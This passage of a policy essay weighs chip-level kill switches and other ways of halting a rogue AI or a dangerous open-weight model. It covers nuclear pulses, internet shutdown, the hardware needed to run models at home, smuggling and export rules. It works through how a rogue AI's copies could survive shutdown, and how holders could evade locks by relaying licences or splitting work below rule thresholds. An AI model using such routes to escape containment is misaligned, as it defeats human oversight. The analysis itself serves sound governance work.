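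The most destructive measure is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls could cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable, and that a government would probably do better to cut the power to targets it has identified.

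The United States could instead try to shut down the internet. It could disable the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have their headquarters on American territory. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and carry on without them. The United States could also try to withdraw the routes that connect the largest networks, but it would need control of many foreign companies. It could not physically cut every connection, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, since copies already on disks could keep running.

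The last measure would use specialised AI against the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other measures but describes them as highly speculative. An AI built to delete the copies might be too weak to succeed if kept under tight control, but might go rogue itself if given more freedom.

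A licensing scheme has some advantages over the pulse and the internet shutdown. The authoriser could reverse it, it would leave power lines and communications intact, and it would stop inference itself. Its main disadvantage is that the locks would have to be in the chips before the crisis began, because nobody could add them to millions of chips during an emergency. Vermeer's advice that governments coordinate and plan in advance therefore applies especially strongly here.

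Vermeer also says that an electromagnetic pulse must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight back. A blanket halt would have to pass the same test. Defenders who used AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software would lose that AI when the licences ran out. If the rogue AI had copies on chips without locks, those copies would keep running, and the halt could leave the defenders worse off.

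## How much hardware an open-weight model needs

A blanket halt would stop only the chips that carry a lock, so its effect depends on where else the model can run. Locks on data-centre accelerators might be enough for a model that needs several of them, but stopping a model that runs on a gaming PC would require locks on ordinary computers too. Where a model can run depends mainly on how much memory its weights take up and how quickly a machine can read them.

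### Fitting the weights into memory

A machine needs room for all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of which are weights:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight / 8

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French developer Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters. Mistral published its weights on Hugging Face at the end of October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). With 4 bits per weight, the model needs:

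1.05 trillion × 4 / 8 = 525 GB

Real files are somewhat larger, because quantisation usually leaves some sensitive weights at higher precision. Mistral's own 4-bit version is about 610 GB, and the company recommends running it on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*.

Other people soon made smaller versions. The guide *Mistral Large 4* from Unsloth, a company that compresses open-weight models, lists each file's size and its agreement with the original. Agreement is the share of cases in which both versions rank the same token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next.

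| Version | File size | Average bits per weight | Agreement with the original | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 4.6 | 97.8% | Four B200 GPUs |
| Larger 2-bit | 378 GB | 2.9 | 95.6% | Mac Studio with 512 GB |
| Smaller 2-bit | 302 GB | 2.3 | 93.9% | Mac Studio with 512 GB |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 1.8 | 90.6% | Mac Studio with 256 GB, or two Nvidia DGX Sparks |

The Mac Studio and the DGX Spark are small desktop computers. At 1 bit, the model's top choice of token differs from the original's about 9% of the time. Many of those differences will be harmless, such as "big" for "large", but a wrong character in a program can break it, and an agent that works for hours has many chances to go wrong. Unsloth has an interest in these files looking good, so independent tests of the model's finished work would be more convincing.

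The same formula shows what a gaming PC can hold. A graphics card with 24 GB of memory has room for at most:

24 billion bytes × 8 / 4 = 48 billion parameters

The practical limit is lower because the card must also store working data on the conversation, which grows with the length of the text. Qwen 3.8 27B, a popular open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits and leaves about 10 GB for that data. Even the 1-bit file of Mistral Large 4 is nearly ten times the size of the card's memory. A program can keep some of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory, but a typical gaming PC has only 16 to 32 GB of it (Spider's Web, *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo*, 2026).

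### How fast it can run

A chip must read weights from memory for every token it generates. Mistral Large 4 uses only a few of its experts for each token, or about 49 billion of its parameters. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) explains that Mistral's figure of 52 billion also counts the layers that convert text to numbers and back. The other parameters must still be in memory because the next token may need different experts.

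At 4 bits, the reading for each token comes to:

49 billion × 4 / 8 = 24.5 GB

If the machine's memory can deliver 1 TB (1,000 GB) a second, the greatest speed is:

1,000 / 24.5 ≈ 41 tokens a second

This limit applies when the machine generates one token at a time for one user. Programs can exceed it by using a small model to predict several tokens ahead and having the large model check them in a single pass. More often, programs run slower than the limit. Hugging Face's staff got about 15 tokens a second from Mistral Large 4 on a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory, according to Spider's Web. That chip reads about 0.8 TB a second, so the limit for any version that fits in memory would be roughly 35 tokens a second or more.

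The number of parameters in use can matter more for speed than the total:

| Model | Memory at 4 bits | Read for each token | Greatest speed at 1 TB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion in use) | 525 GB | 24.5 GB | 41 tokens a second |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (all 27 billion in use) | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 74 tokens a second |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B (35 billion parameters, 3 billion in use) | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 667 tokens a second |

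The best gaming cards have about this much memory bandwidth or more, so a model that fits on one can generate text at least as fast as most people read, and often many times faster.

### Desktop computers, small clusters and pooled machines

Desktop computers with a large shared memory have done the most to change what hardware a large model needs. An ordinary PC's graphics card can read quickly only from its own small memory, but a Mac Studio's processor and graphics circuits share one large pool. The newest version, with Apple's M5 Ultra chip, offers up to 512 GB and reads 1.2 TB a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio*. The 256 GB model that the magazine tested costs about $12,300, and buyers wait 13 to 15 weeks for delivery. Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis* describes using a similar machine for over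 a month, including eight-hour sessions without a break. So these computers are already a practical but expensive way to run large models.

Writing speed overstates how well these machines run AI agents, because an agent spends much of its time reading files, web pages and its own earlier steps. In the magazine's tests, the Mac took between 10 and 25 minutes to read the longest texts given to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model. A pair of machines like the DGX Spark, connected by a cable and costing around $15,000 to $20,000 together, took less than five minutes.

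Better software can also close much of the gap without new hardware. When the testers changed the program that ran GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the same Mac generated text about three times as fast. A rule that exempted machines too slow to matter could therefore be out of date within months.

Four data-centre GPUs are much more powerful than a desktop. Each B200 reads about 8 TB a second, and a server can read the weights once to generate the next token in many conversations. This technique, called batching, is the main reason data centres can serve so many users per chip. A desktop can batch too, but it has less memory for the extra conversations and less computing power to process them.

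People could also pool ordinary machines over the internet. Suppose that volunteers split the 525 GB of Mistral Large 4 among 22 gaming cards, the fewest that could hold it. Each token has to pass through all 22 in turn, because each card holds different layers of the model. If every link between two machines takes 50 milliseconds, the delay is:

22 × 0.05 = 1.1 seconds per token

A 1,000-token answer would take about 18 minutes. The pool could work on other conversations in the meantime, so its total output might still be useful, but any one agent would be very slow. The chain would also stop whenever somebody switched off a PC, until another machine took over that PC's layers.

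Running a complete small model on each PC would be much simpler. The copies would not need to exchange data for every token, and losing one machine would stop only one copy. A criminal group that had broken into thousands of gaming PCs could do this without buying any chips. Whether that would be dangerous depends on how capable a model that fits on one graphics card can be.

### How far open models trail closed ones

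Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines the results of many tests, the average gap was 8 points. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese developer Moonshot in April, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158.2.

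The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score must be higher, the lag rises to six months. Even that may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and developers of closed models sometimes don't release their best ones.

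When the goal is to shut down a dangerous model, its ability to attack computer systems matters more than its general score. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks. The strongest open model it tested was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, on short, narrow tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November, in longer attacks on simulated networks. It therefore lagged the closed models by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for earlier open models.

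The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A model only a few months behind could still be much weaker, because AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April, from two closed models.

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* on 16 October, is that open models are six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The top open model by then was GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the new estimate doesn't necessarily mean that open models have fallen further behind since July. Both estimates suggest that if a closed model gains an ability to attack computers in January, an open model with the same ability could be available to download by the summer.

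Mistral claims that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate Mistral measured among open models. The refusals help against casual misuse, but someone with the weights can train them away.

### How far behind are models that fit on one card?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI warned that the gap may be somewhat longer in everyday use, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

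That estimate is more than a year old, but a newer model fits it fairly well. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of the 35-billion-parameter model in the table above, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the lag was about ten months. The margin of error is wide, from 141 to 151, and compressing the model to 4 bits would reduce its quality somewhat. Still, GPT-4, the best model in the world in early 2023, scored only 126.

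Models that need a desktop like the Mac Studio come much closer to the best open models. The 256 GB machine can hold GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 2 bits. Mistral reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of programming ability, and Mistral Large 4 scored 19.7%. On an index of finding, reproducing and repairing security flaws, the DeepSeek model led by 57% to 51%. These results are probably for the uncompressed model, so the 2-bit version may do worse. But Mistral had no reason to overstate a competitor's scores, and its figures suggest that a model running on a $12,300 desktop would not be far behind the best open models.

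A trillion parameters is therefore a poor guide to the hardware a dangerous model would need. Lautier reports that when Mistral released Large 4, the company's Pierre Stock said a family of smaller models would follow within a month, including one for laptops.

### Does strong performance need a data centre?

A model's performance depends on its weights and on how much computing it does for each task. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and an agent may try a problem hundreds of times. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this reliance on inference could make open weights less useful and less dangerous. If a model needs a great deal of inference to do well, someone who downloads its weights avoids the cost of training but still has to find and pay for the chips to run it.

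Ord's argument supports chip locks, although he doesn't make it for that purpose. If a model needs 100 times as much inference for each task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks at once. A task that took a desktop computer an hour would take more than four days. Anyone running a large operation would need data-centre chips, which an authoriser has the best chance of controlling.

In October, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If a tenth of the $1,000 had paid for output at Mistral's price of $2.10 per million tokens, the output would be about 48 million tokens. A computer writing 15 tokens a second would need 37 days to produce that much, and by then the update would probably have reached most users. A hundred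 such computers might take nine hours, if they could try different approaches at the same time.

These numbers are rough, since GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4 have different prices and a faster program could shorten the wait. But they show that a slow machine can fail at a task even when the model on it is capable enough. Relying on slow hardware to stop attackers has a weakness, though, because $1,000 is very little money. An attacker with a stolen credit card could rent the computing from a cloud company, and a chip lock wouldn't stop a customer whose provider had valid licences.

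Ord's argument also has a less reassuring side. As a rule of thumb, he counts each tenfold increase in inference as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. On that basis, someone limited to a model with a tenth of the training could match a better one by using about 27 times as much inference:

10^(1 / 0.7) ≈ 27

A home computer would then need 27 hours for work that would otherwise take one hour. The delay would ruin an attack that depended on speed but would hardly matter for an attack planned a month ahead. Extra inference helps most when a program can check the answer, and an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. However, Ord notes that many methods stop improving at some point no matter how long the model runs, so extra running time cannot always make up for a weaker model.

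Ansari describes longer reasoning and compression onto consumer hardware as trends that move AI's abilities away from the training run, where most current rules apply. The two trends have opposite effects on chip locks. Longer reasoning makes large amounts of computing more valuable, whereas compression lets people do more without a data centre. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that capable, efficient open-weight models make control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete.

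The evidence since Ord wrote is mixed. Small models have gone well past GPT-4, whereas he was considering a future in which training stalled at about that level and most further gains came from inference. Some of the small models' improvement comes from reasoning for longer, but they can do that reasoning on a gaming graphics card. Inference can also become more efficient. In three weeks of extra training, Mistral raised Large 4's score on a test of command-line work from 28% to 41%, while the model generated 30% fewer tokens.

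However, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). People who run AI on a large scale are competing for scarce data-centre chips, so spare gaming PCs are evidently not enough for them. Ord is therefore probably right about large operations, while his critics are right that much of what a single user could want no longer needs a data centre.

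The hardware needed for a given ability also shrinks over time. If large open models trail the frontier by about four to seven months, and models that run on a single card trail it by six to twelve, a new ability may need large machines for only a few months after it first appears in open weights. Locks on data-centre chips could limit how widely people used it during those months. After that, they would limit only people who wanted to run more copies than their ordinary computers could handle.

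### One running copy or thousands of agents

Suppose a criminal group has 500 diverted B200s and runs Mistral Large 4 on 125 servers with four chips each. If every server can handle 100 agents at once, the group can run 12,500 agents. If the chips' licences then expire and the group can't bypass the lock, it could buy ten Mac Studios for $123,000 and run ten slower agents with the 1-bit version of the model, or perhaps a few dozen if each machine handled several.

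This would be a reduction of more than 99%. To replace all 12,500 agents at one per machine, the group would need $154 million worth of Mac Studios, and an order that large would be hard to hide. A chip lock could therefore plausibly stop the group from running a large model on a large scale. That would help against attacks that need many agents, such as probing thousands of companies at once or holding personal conversations with a million potential victims.

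A hardware kill switch would do little against harms that need only one running copy of a model. A model that can explain how to make a weapon needs to do so only once, and a working attack on a browser can be copied as easily as any other program. A slow home computer may be enough for these harms, and the authoriser could not stop it unless consumer chips had locks too.

The group could instead switch to a smaller model. If a 27-billion-parameter model could hold the conversations well enough, 12,500 hijacked gaming PCs would give the group as many agents as it had before, without any data-centre chips. The group probably wouldn't need the best model available to send convincing messages, but it might need it to break into a well-defended network. An authoriser would need to know which of these the group was attempting before it could tell whether a halt would work.

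## Which chips would carry the lock

A criminal group that lost the use of its locked accelerators could look for unlocked ones. Data centres already hold millions of these, and every accelerator sold before the lock is ready adds to the supply. The fourth premise, that enough of the hardware would carry the lock, depends on how quickly locked chips replace unlocked ones and on who makes and holds the chips that remain unlocked.

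### How many accelerators there are

The five largest designers of AI accelerators had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia designed about half of them, and its chips supplied over 66% of the total computing power. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI also counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The total is about 20 million in this unit too. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were operating at the end of 2025, since new chips take time to install.

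Google comes second. Its own accelerators, called TPUs, amounted to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the rest. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the computing power that each company shipped in the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
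|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Chips from the last two years make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so recent shipments are a good guide to the installed base. If only Nvidia and Google fitted locks, about 87% of new computing power would have them. Production has since grown considerably. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, double the second quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

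### How long a lock would take to spread

In 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms of this kind, as Ansari reports. They expected the mechanisms to take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work began in January 2027, the first locked chips would arrive between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and locks would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie's firmware lock could come sooner but would be weaker.

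Locked chips could make up most of the world's computing power well before those four years were over, because the total is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continues, the total will eventually double about every nine months too. The 2025 figures fit this pattern fairly well, since shipments in the last quarter of 2025 were about 23% of all the computing power sold by then, and steady doubling would make them 21%.

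Suppose that every new chip has the lock from a certain day, and that no old chips fail. Then:

unlocked share = 1 / 2^(months / 9)

after 24 months: 1 / 2^(24 / 9) ≈ 16%

after 48 months: 1 / 2^(48 / 9) ≈ 2.5%

If total computing power doubled every ten months instead, 19% of it would still be unlocked after two years and 4% after four. If growth slowed and doubling took two years, the shares would be 50% and 25%.

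The unlocked share falls only because new chips join the total. The amount of unlocked computing power stays the same until the chips fail or somebody collects them. Epoch AI says how long chips last is disputed, but thinks many sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. If a tenth of them failed each year, about two-thirds would still work after four years, or 13 million out of an initial 20 million.

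The share is useful for estimating how much of the world's AI work a halt would stop. The number of unlocked chips matters more for halting a model that needs few chips, because the holder only has to find enough of them to run it. A group that wanted 500 accelerators would need fewer than one in 25,000 of those 13 million, even if the 13 million had become a small percentage of the world's computing power.

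The stock of unlocked chips would also keep growing while engineers developed the lock. At the present rate, unlocked computing power would reach four times today's level after 18 months and about 40 times after four years, though growth may well slow before then. Even so, a simple firmware lock released early could cover more of the chips in use in 2030 than a much stronger lock released late.

### Data-centre chips already in use

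A firmware update could add licences to some chips already in use, and Nvidia's H100 appears to have the security features this would need. Google keeps most TPUs in its own data centres, so it could install the update without having to persuade thousands of customers. But a government could already stop those chips by ordering Google to shut them down.

Older chips are harder to deal with. The A100 has about a third of the computing power of its successor, the H100, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 215,000 A100s in the third quarter of 2022 alone. Eight A100s with 80 GB of memory each can hold Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits per weight. If only a tenth of that quarter's chips were the 80 GB version and still worked, they could hold about 2,700 copies of the model.

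Someone would first have to find the chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks accelerator clusters and counts 41,208 A100s, less than a fifth of the number sold in that one quarter. The rest are presumably in smaller or less public installations, or have been retired. Nvidia and the companies that build servers should have better sales records, but these may not show who bought the chips second-hand.

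In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate how ready various means of control are. They give a "high" rating, meaning there is no technological hurdle, to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, including past shipments. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work. They recommend starting international tracking soon because delay will make it harder. This is good advice even if nobody builds a lock, since chips change hands.

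Old accelerators also remain useful for running models after developers stop using them for the largest training runs. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip did, and that such chips stay in wide use while newer ones replace them at the frontier. A company that replaces its A100s may sell them to a less scrupulous buyer with less money. Once new chips had locks, old chips without them would be worth more to anyone who expected to be refused a licence.

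A government could try to buy up old accelerators that lack the lock. A million of them at $3,000 each would cost $3 billion, which a large government could afford. But the owners most willing to sell would be those who didn't need an unlocked chip, and a criminal group would keep its own.

### Gaming cards and ordinary computers

Epoch AI's totals count dedicated accelerators but not gaming cards, desktop computers or ordinary processors. A lock limited to data-centre chips would also leave out that hardware, although a gaming card can run a fairly capable model and a large desktop can run a better one.

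Barnett and colleagues mention limiting sales of personal computers and gaming cards, and possibly requiring monitoring on certain hardware. They rate this "low" in readiness, meaning it has no working prototype and important parts of it are undefined. They hope consumer computers could stay exempt from controls, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous activities need very little computing power.

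A dangerous open-weight model would meet the first condition as soon as enough people had downloaded it, and compression could help it meet the second. So the exemption would be hardest to defend for the models that the kill switch is meant to stop. Ending it would mean putting locks in personal computers and renewing a licence for each one. Computers sold earlier would remain unlocked, as would older accelerators.

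Another approach would be to tie the model to the hardware. Barnett and colleagues list models that can run only on specific chips, so that someone who steals the weights can't easily use them. A developer who released such a model for locked chips would not need to worry about unlocked ones. But Barnett and colleagues rate this "low" as well, and it wouldn't affect weights that are already public. It would also remove much of the appeal of an open release, which is that people can run and change the model on machines of their choice.

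### Smuggled chips

Smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). This is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of it. The estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000, three times as many as in 2024.

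The largest alleged smuggling cases involve companies that can buy chips legally. US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it bought. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's checks found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI notes that most such allegations remain unproven in court and that some of the missing chips may not have reached China.

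The chips that smugglers have already moved have no lock. If future chips had one, a front company would have to keep requesting licences for chips it no longer held, which it could do by relaying messages between the authoriser and the chips' new owner. The authoriser might catch the company through location checks, or by noticing that the company's building was too small for the servers it claimed to run.

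An authoriser with convincing evidence that chips had been diverted could refuse those licences. But if investigators detected only a quarter of smuggled chips, and the renewal process caught none of the rest, the other three-quarters would keep receiving licences.

Chips without locks might also be easy to buy in China. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal there, and that reporters have found dozens of vendors. One vendor told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

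### Makers outside the rule

An American rule could cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, but Chinese makers would have no reason to obey it. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips to their home market. Huawei supplied about 812,000 of these, and Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, supplied 256,000. Epoch AI's totals include Huawei but not the smaller Chinese makers, so they somewhat understate how much hardware the rule would not cover.

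Chinese data centres still have far less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This shortage is a serious handicap for training a frontier model, but it matters much less for running an open-weight model, which may need only a server or two for each copy.

Even a small share of unlocked production would change the replacement example considerably. If total computing power still doubled every nine months and no chips failed, the results would be:

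| Share of new computing power without locks | Unlocked share after 24 months | Unlocked share after 48 months | Unlocked amount after 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2.5% | The same as at the start |
| 3%, about Huawei's share in late 2025 | 18% | 5% | 2.2 times as much |
| 20% | 33% | 22% | 8.9 times as much |

If 3% of production were outside the rule, locked chips would still do about 95% of the world's AI computing after four years, but the world would have more than twice as much unlocked computing power as when the lock was introduced. The Chinese government could require its own lock, but a halt would then need its consent.

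### Would buyers choose unlocked chips?

Foreign customers who learned that another government could stop their chips might prefer a supplier whose chips had no lock. A lock could then reduce Nvidia's sales and help Huawei grow, leaving more of the world's hardware outside the authoriser's control. This is a strong objection to a lock imposed by one country, since the customers most worried about a shutdown would be the most likely to switch.

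The usual reply is that customers have few other suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. According to Epoch AI, three companies make most of the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A customer who left Nvidia for AMD would still be buying chips made by TSMC. If the United States and a few allies agreed on a lock, they could require it on nearly all leading chips.

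IFP, a think tank that supports export restrictions on AI chips, responds similarly to the claim that those restrictions help Huawei. It argues that Chinese companies can't produce enough chips even for their own market, because export controls deny them the equipment to make more. It also expects the Chinese government to create demand for domestic chips whatever the United States does.

The evidence mostly supports the reply for large buyers. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped less than a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia, so it could have replaced only a small part of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had also fallen below 60% as the government pushed data centres towards domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware, even without a kill switch to drive customers away. But American export bans contributed to the fall, so it doesn't clearly show what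 buyers would do on their own.

The reply is weaker for small buyers, because Huawei could supply 500 chips to someone it wanted to help even though it can't supply the whole world. The reply also may not hold for long. Ansari warns that the period in which chip manufacturing is concentrated enough for such controls is shrinking, and may last only about as long as it would take to develop and spread them. If Chinese production grew quickly in the meantime, a lock announced now could become widespread just as buyers gained a real alternative.

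### What a lock adds to an order

The owners of most accelerators would probably obey a lawful order to stop a model. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. American courts can reach their staff, offices and bank accounts. All except Meta rent out computing power on a large scale, so an order to them would also cover many customers who own no chips.

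Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data they move, for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates such records "currently deployable" for monitoring. Barnett and colleagues likewise rate the readiness of controls applied at the data centre as "high" and that of controls built into chips as "low".

An order to a cloud company can also be faster and more precise than a lock, because the company can close one customer's account within minutes. If the company cooperates, a lock would mainly be a backup, for example if attackers had taken over the company's own controls.

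A government can restrict access to AI chips without a lock, as a recent American rule does. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

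Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a government licence if they know the data centre gives companies from China or certain other countries access to a large amount of computing power. The chip doesn't check for this licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers.

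The rule applies to chips already installed abroad, which are too late to have a lock fitted in the factory. A Malaysian data centre that bought its accelerators two years ago may need a licence to start renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

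That penalty, like a refusal by Nvidia to sell, wouldn't stop the chips a company already has. The authoriser could stop them if they had a lock. The case for adding a lock to a legal order is clearest here, because the government knows where the chips are and who holds them, and lacks only a way to make the holder comply.

The rule has other limits as a way to stop an open-weight model. It depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power, not on which model is running. A criminal group with a company in an unlisted country could rent chips freely, and a Chinese customer could spread its work among several unconnected data centres that each stayed below the threshold. Even 750 H100s could run about 90 copies of Mistral Large 4, each serving many users at once. But the customer records could help investigators identify who was renting the chips, and a government could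 write a different rule for a dangerous model.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to expand its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). CBS News reports that Nvidia backs legislation that would give the new rule explicit authority. The company opposes kill switches, but the two positions are consistent because the rule restricts what customers do with Nvidia's chips without giving anyone a way to turn them off.

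A lock would therefore make the most difference where a chip has one and its holder would refuse an order:

| Chip and holder | Could an order stop the model? | What would a lock add? |
|---|---|---|
| Any chip in a cooperative cloud | Yes, often for one customer at a time | A backup |
| New Nvidia chip in a foreign data centre that ignores the order | Only with help from the local government | A way to stop the chip, if the lock holds |
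| New Nvidia chip that smugglers have diverted | Only if someone finds it | A way to stop the chip, if the authoriser knows it is missing |
| Old accelerator held by a criminal group | Only if someone finds it | Nothing |
| Huawei chip in China | Only if the Chinese government agrees | Nothing, unless China fits its own lock |
| Gaming PC | Only if someone finds the owner | Nothing, unless consumer chips have locks too |

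No chip is in the second or third row yet, because none has been sold with such a lock. The smuggling estimate gives a rough idea of how large the third row could become. If every chip sold in 2025 had carried a lock, the chips smuggled to China that year, equal to about 480,000 H100s, could have been shut down even though no court order could have done it. They provide enough computing power to run an open-weight model on a very large scale. But the same group of holders could have fallen back on the unlocked chips smuggled in 2024, equal to about 159,000 H100s.

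## Who would hold the keys, and how governments could abuse them

A lock that could stop a smuggler's accelerators could also stop those of a newspaper, a university or a friendly country. The chip checks only whether its licence has a valid signature, so its owner has to trust whoever holds the signing keys. The key holders might threaten to stop another country's computers to win a dispute, or cut off critics or business rivals at home. They might also lose the keys, let somebody steal them, or keep renewing licences during an emergency in which the chips should stop.

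### Nvidia's objection and the Clipper chip

Nvidia published its case against kill switches, Reber's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in August 2025. Reber lists critical uses of the company's GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic management. He argues that a built-in way to turn them off would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

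Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It offered strong encryption, but the government kept access to spare keys that could decrypt users' conversations. Reber writes that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, that the stored keys gave attackers a central target, and that the government's access made users trust it less.

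The Clipper chip is a good precedent for the distrust a kill switch would meet, but a less exact one for the technical danger. Its best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users keep the encryption while making the government's spare keys useless. This is closer to an owner defeating a chip lock than to a hacker taking one over. Another difference is that someone who stole Clipper keys could have listened to private conversations, whereas someone who stole a licence key could run chips without permission but could not read what they were computing.

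Reber objects particularly to controls that work without the user's "knowledge and consent". Buyers would know about a licensing scheme set up by law, but their consent would mean little if every good accelerator had the same lock. His warning about single points of failure applies whether or not a scheme is secret, and any plan for holding the keys has to address it.

### Coercing other countries

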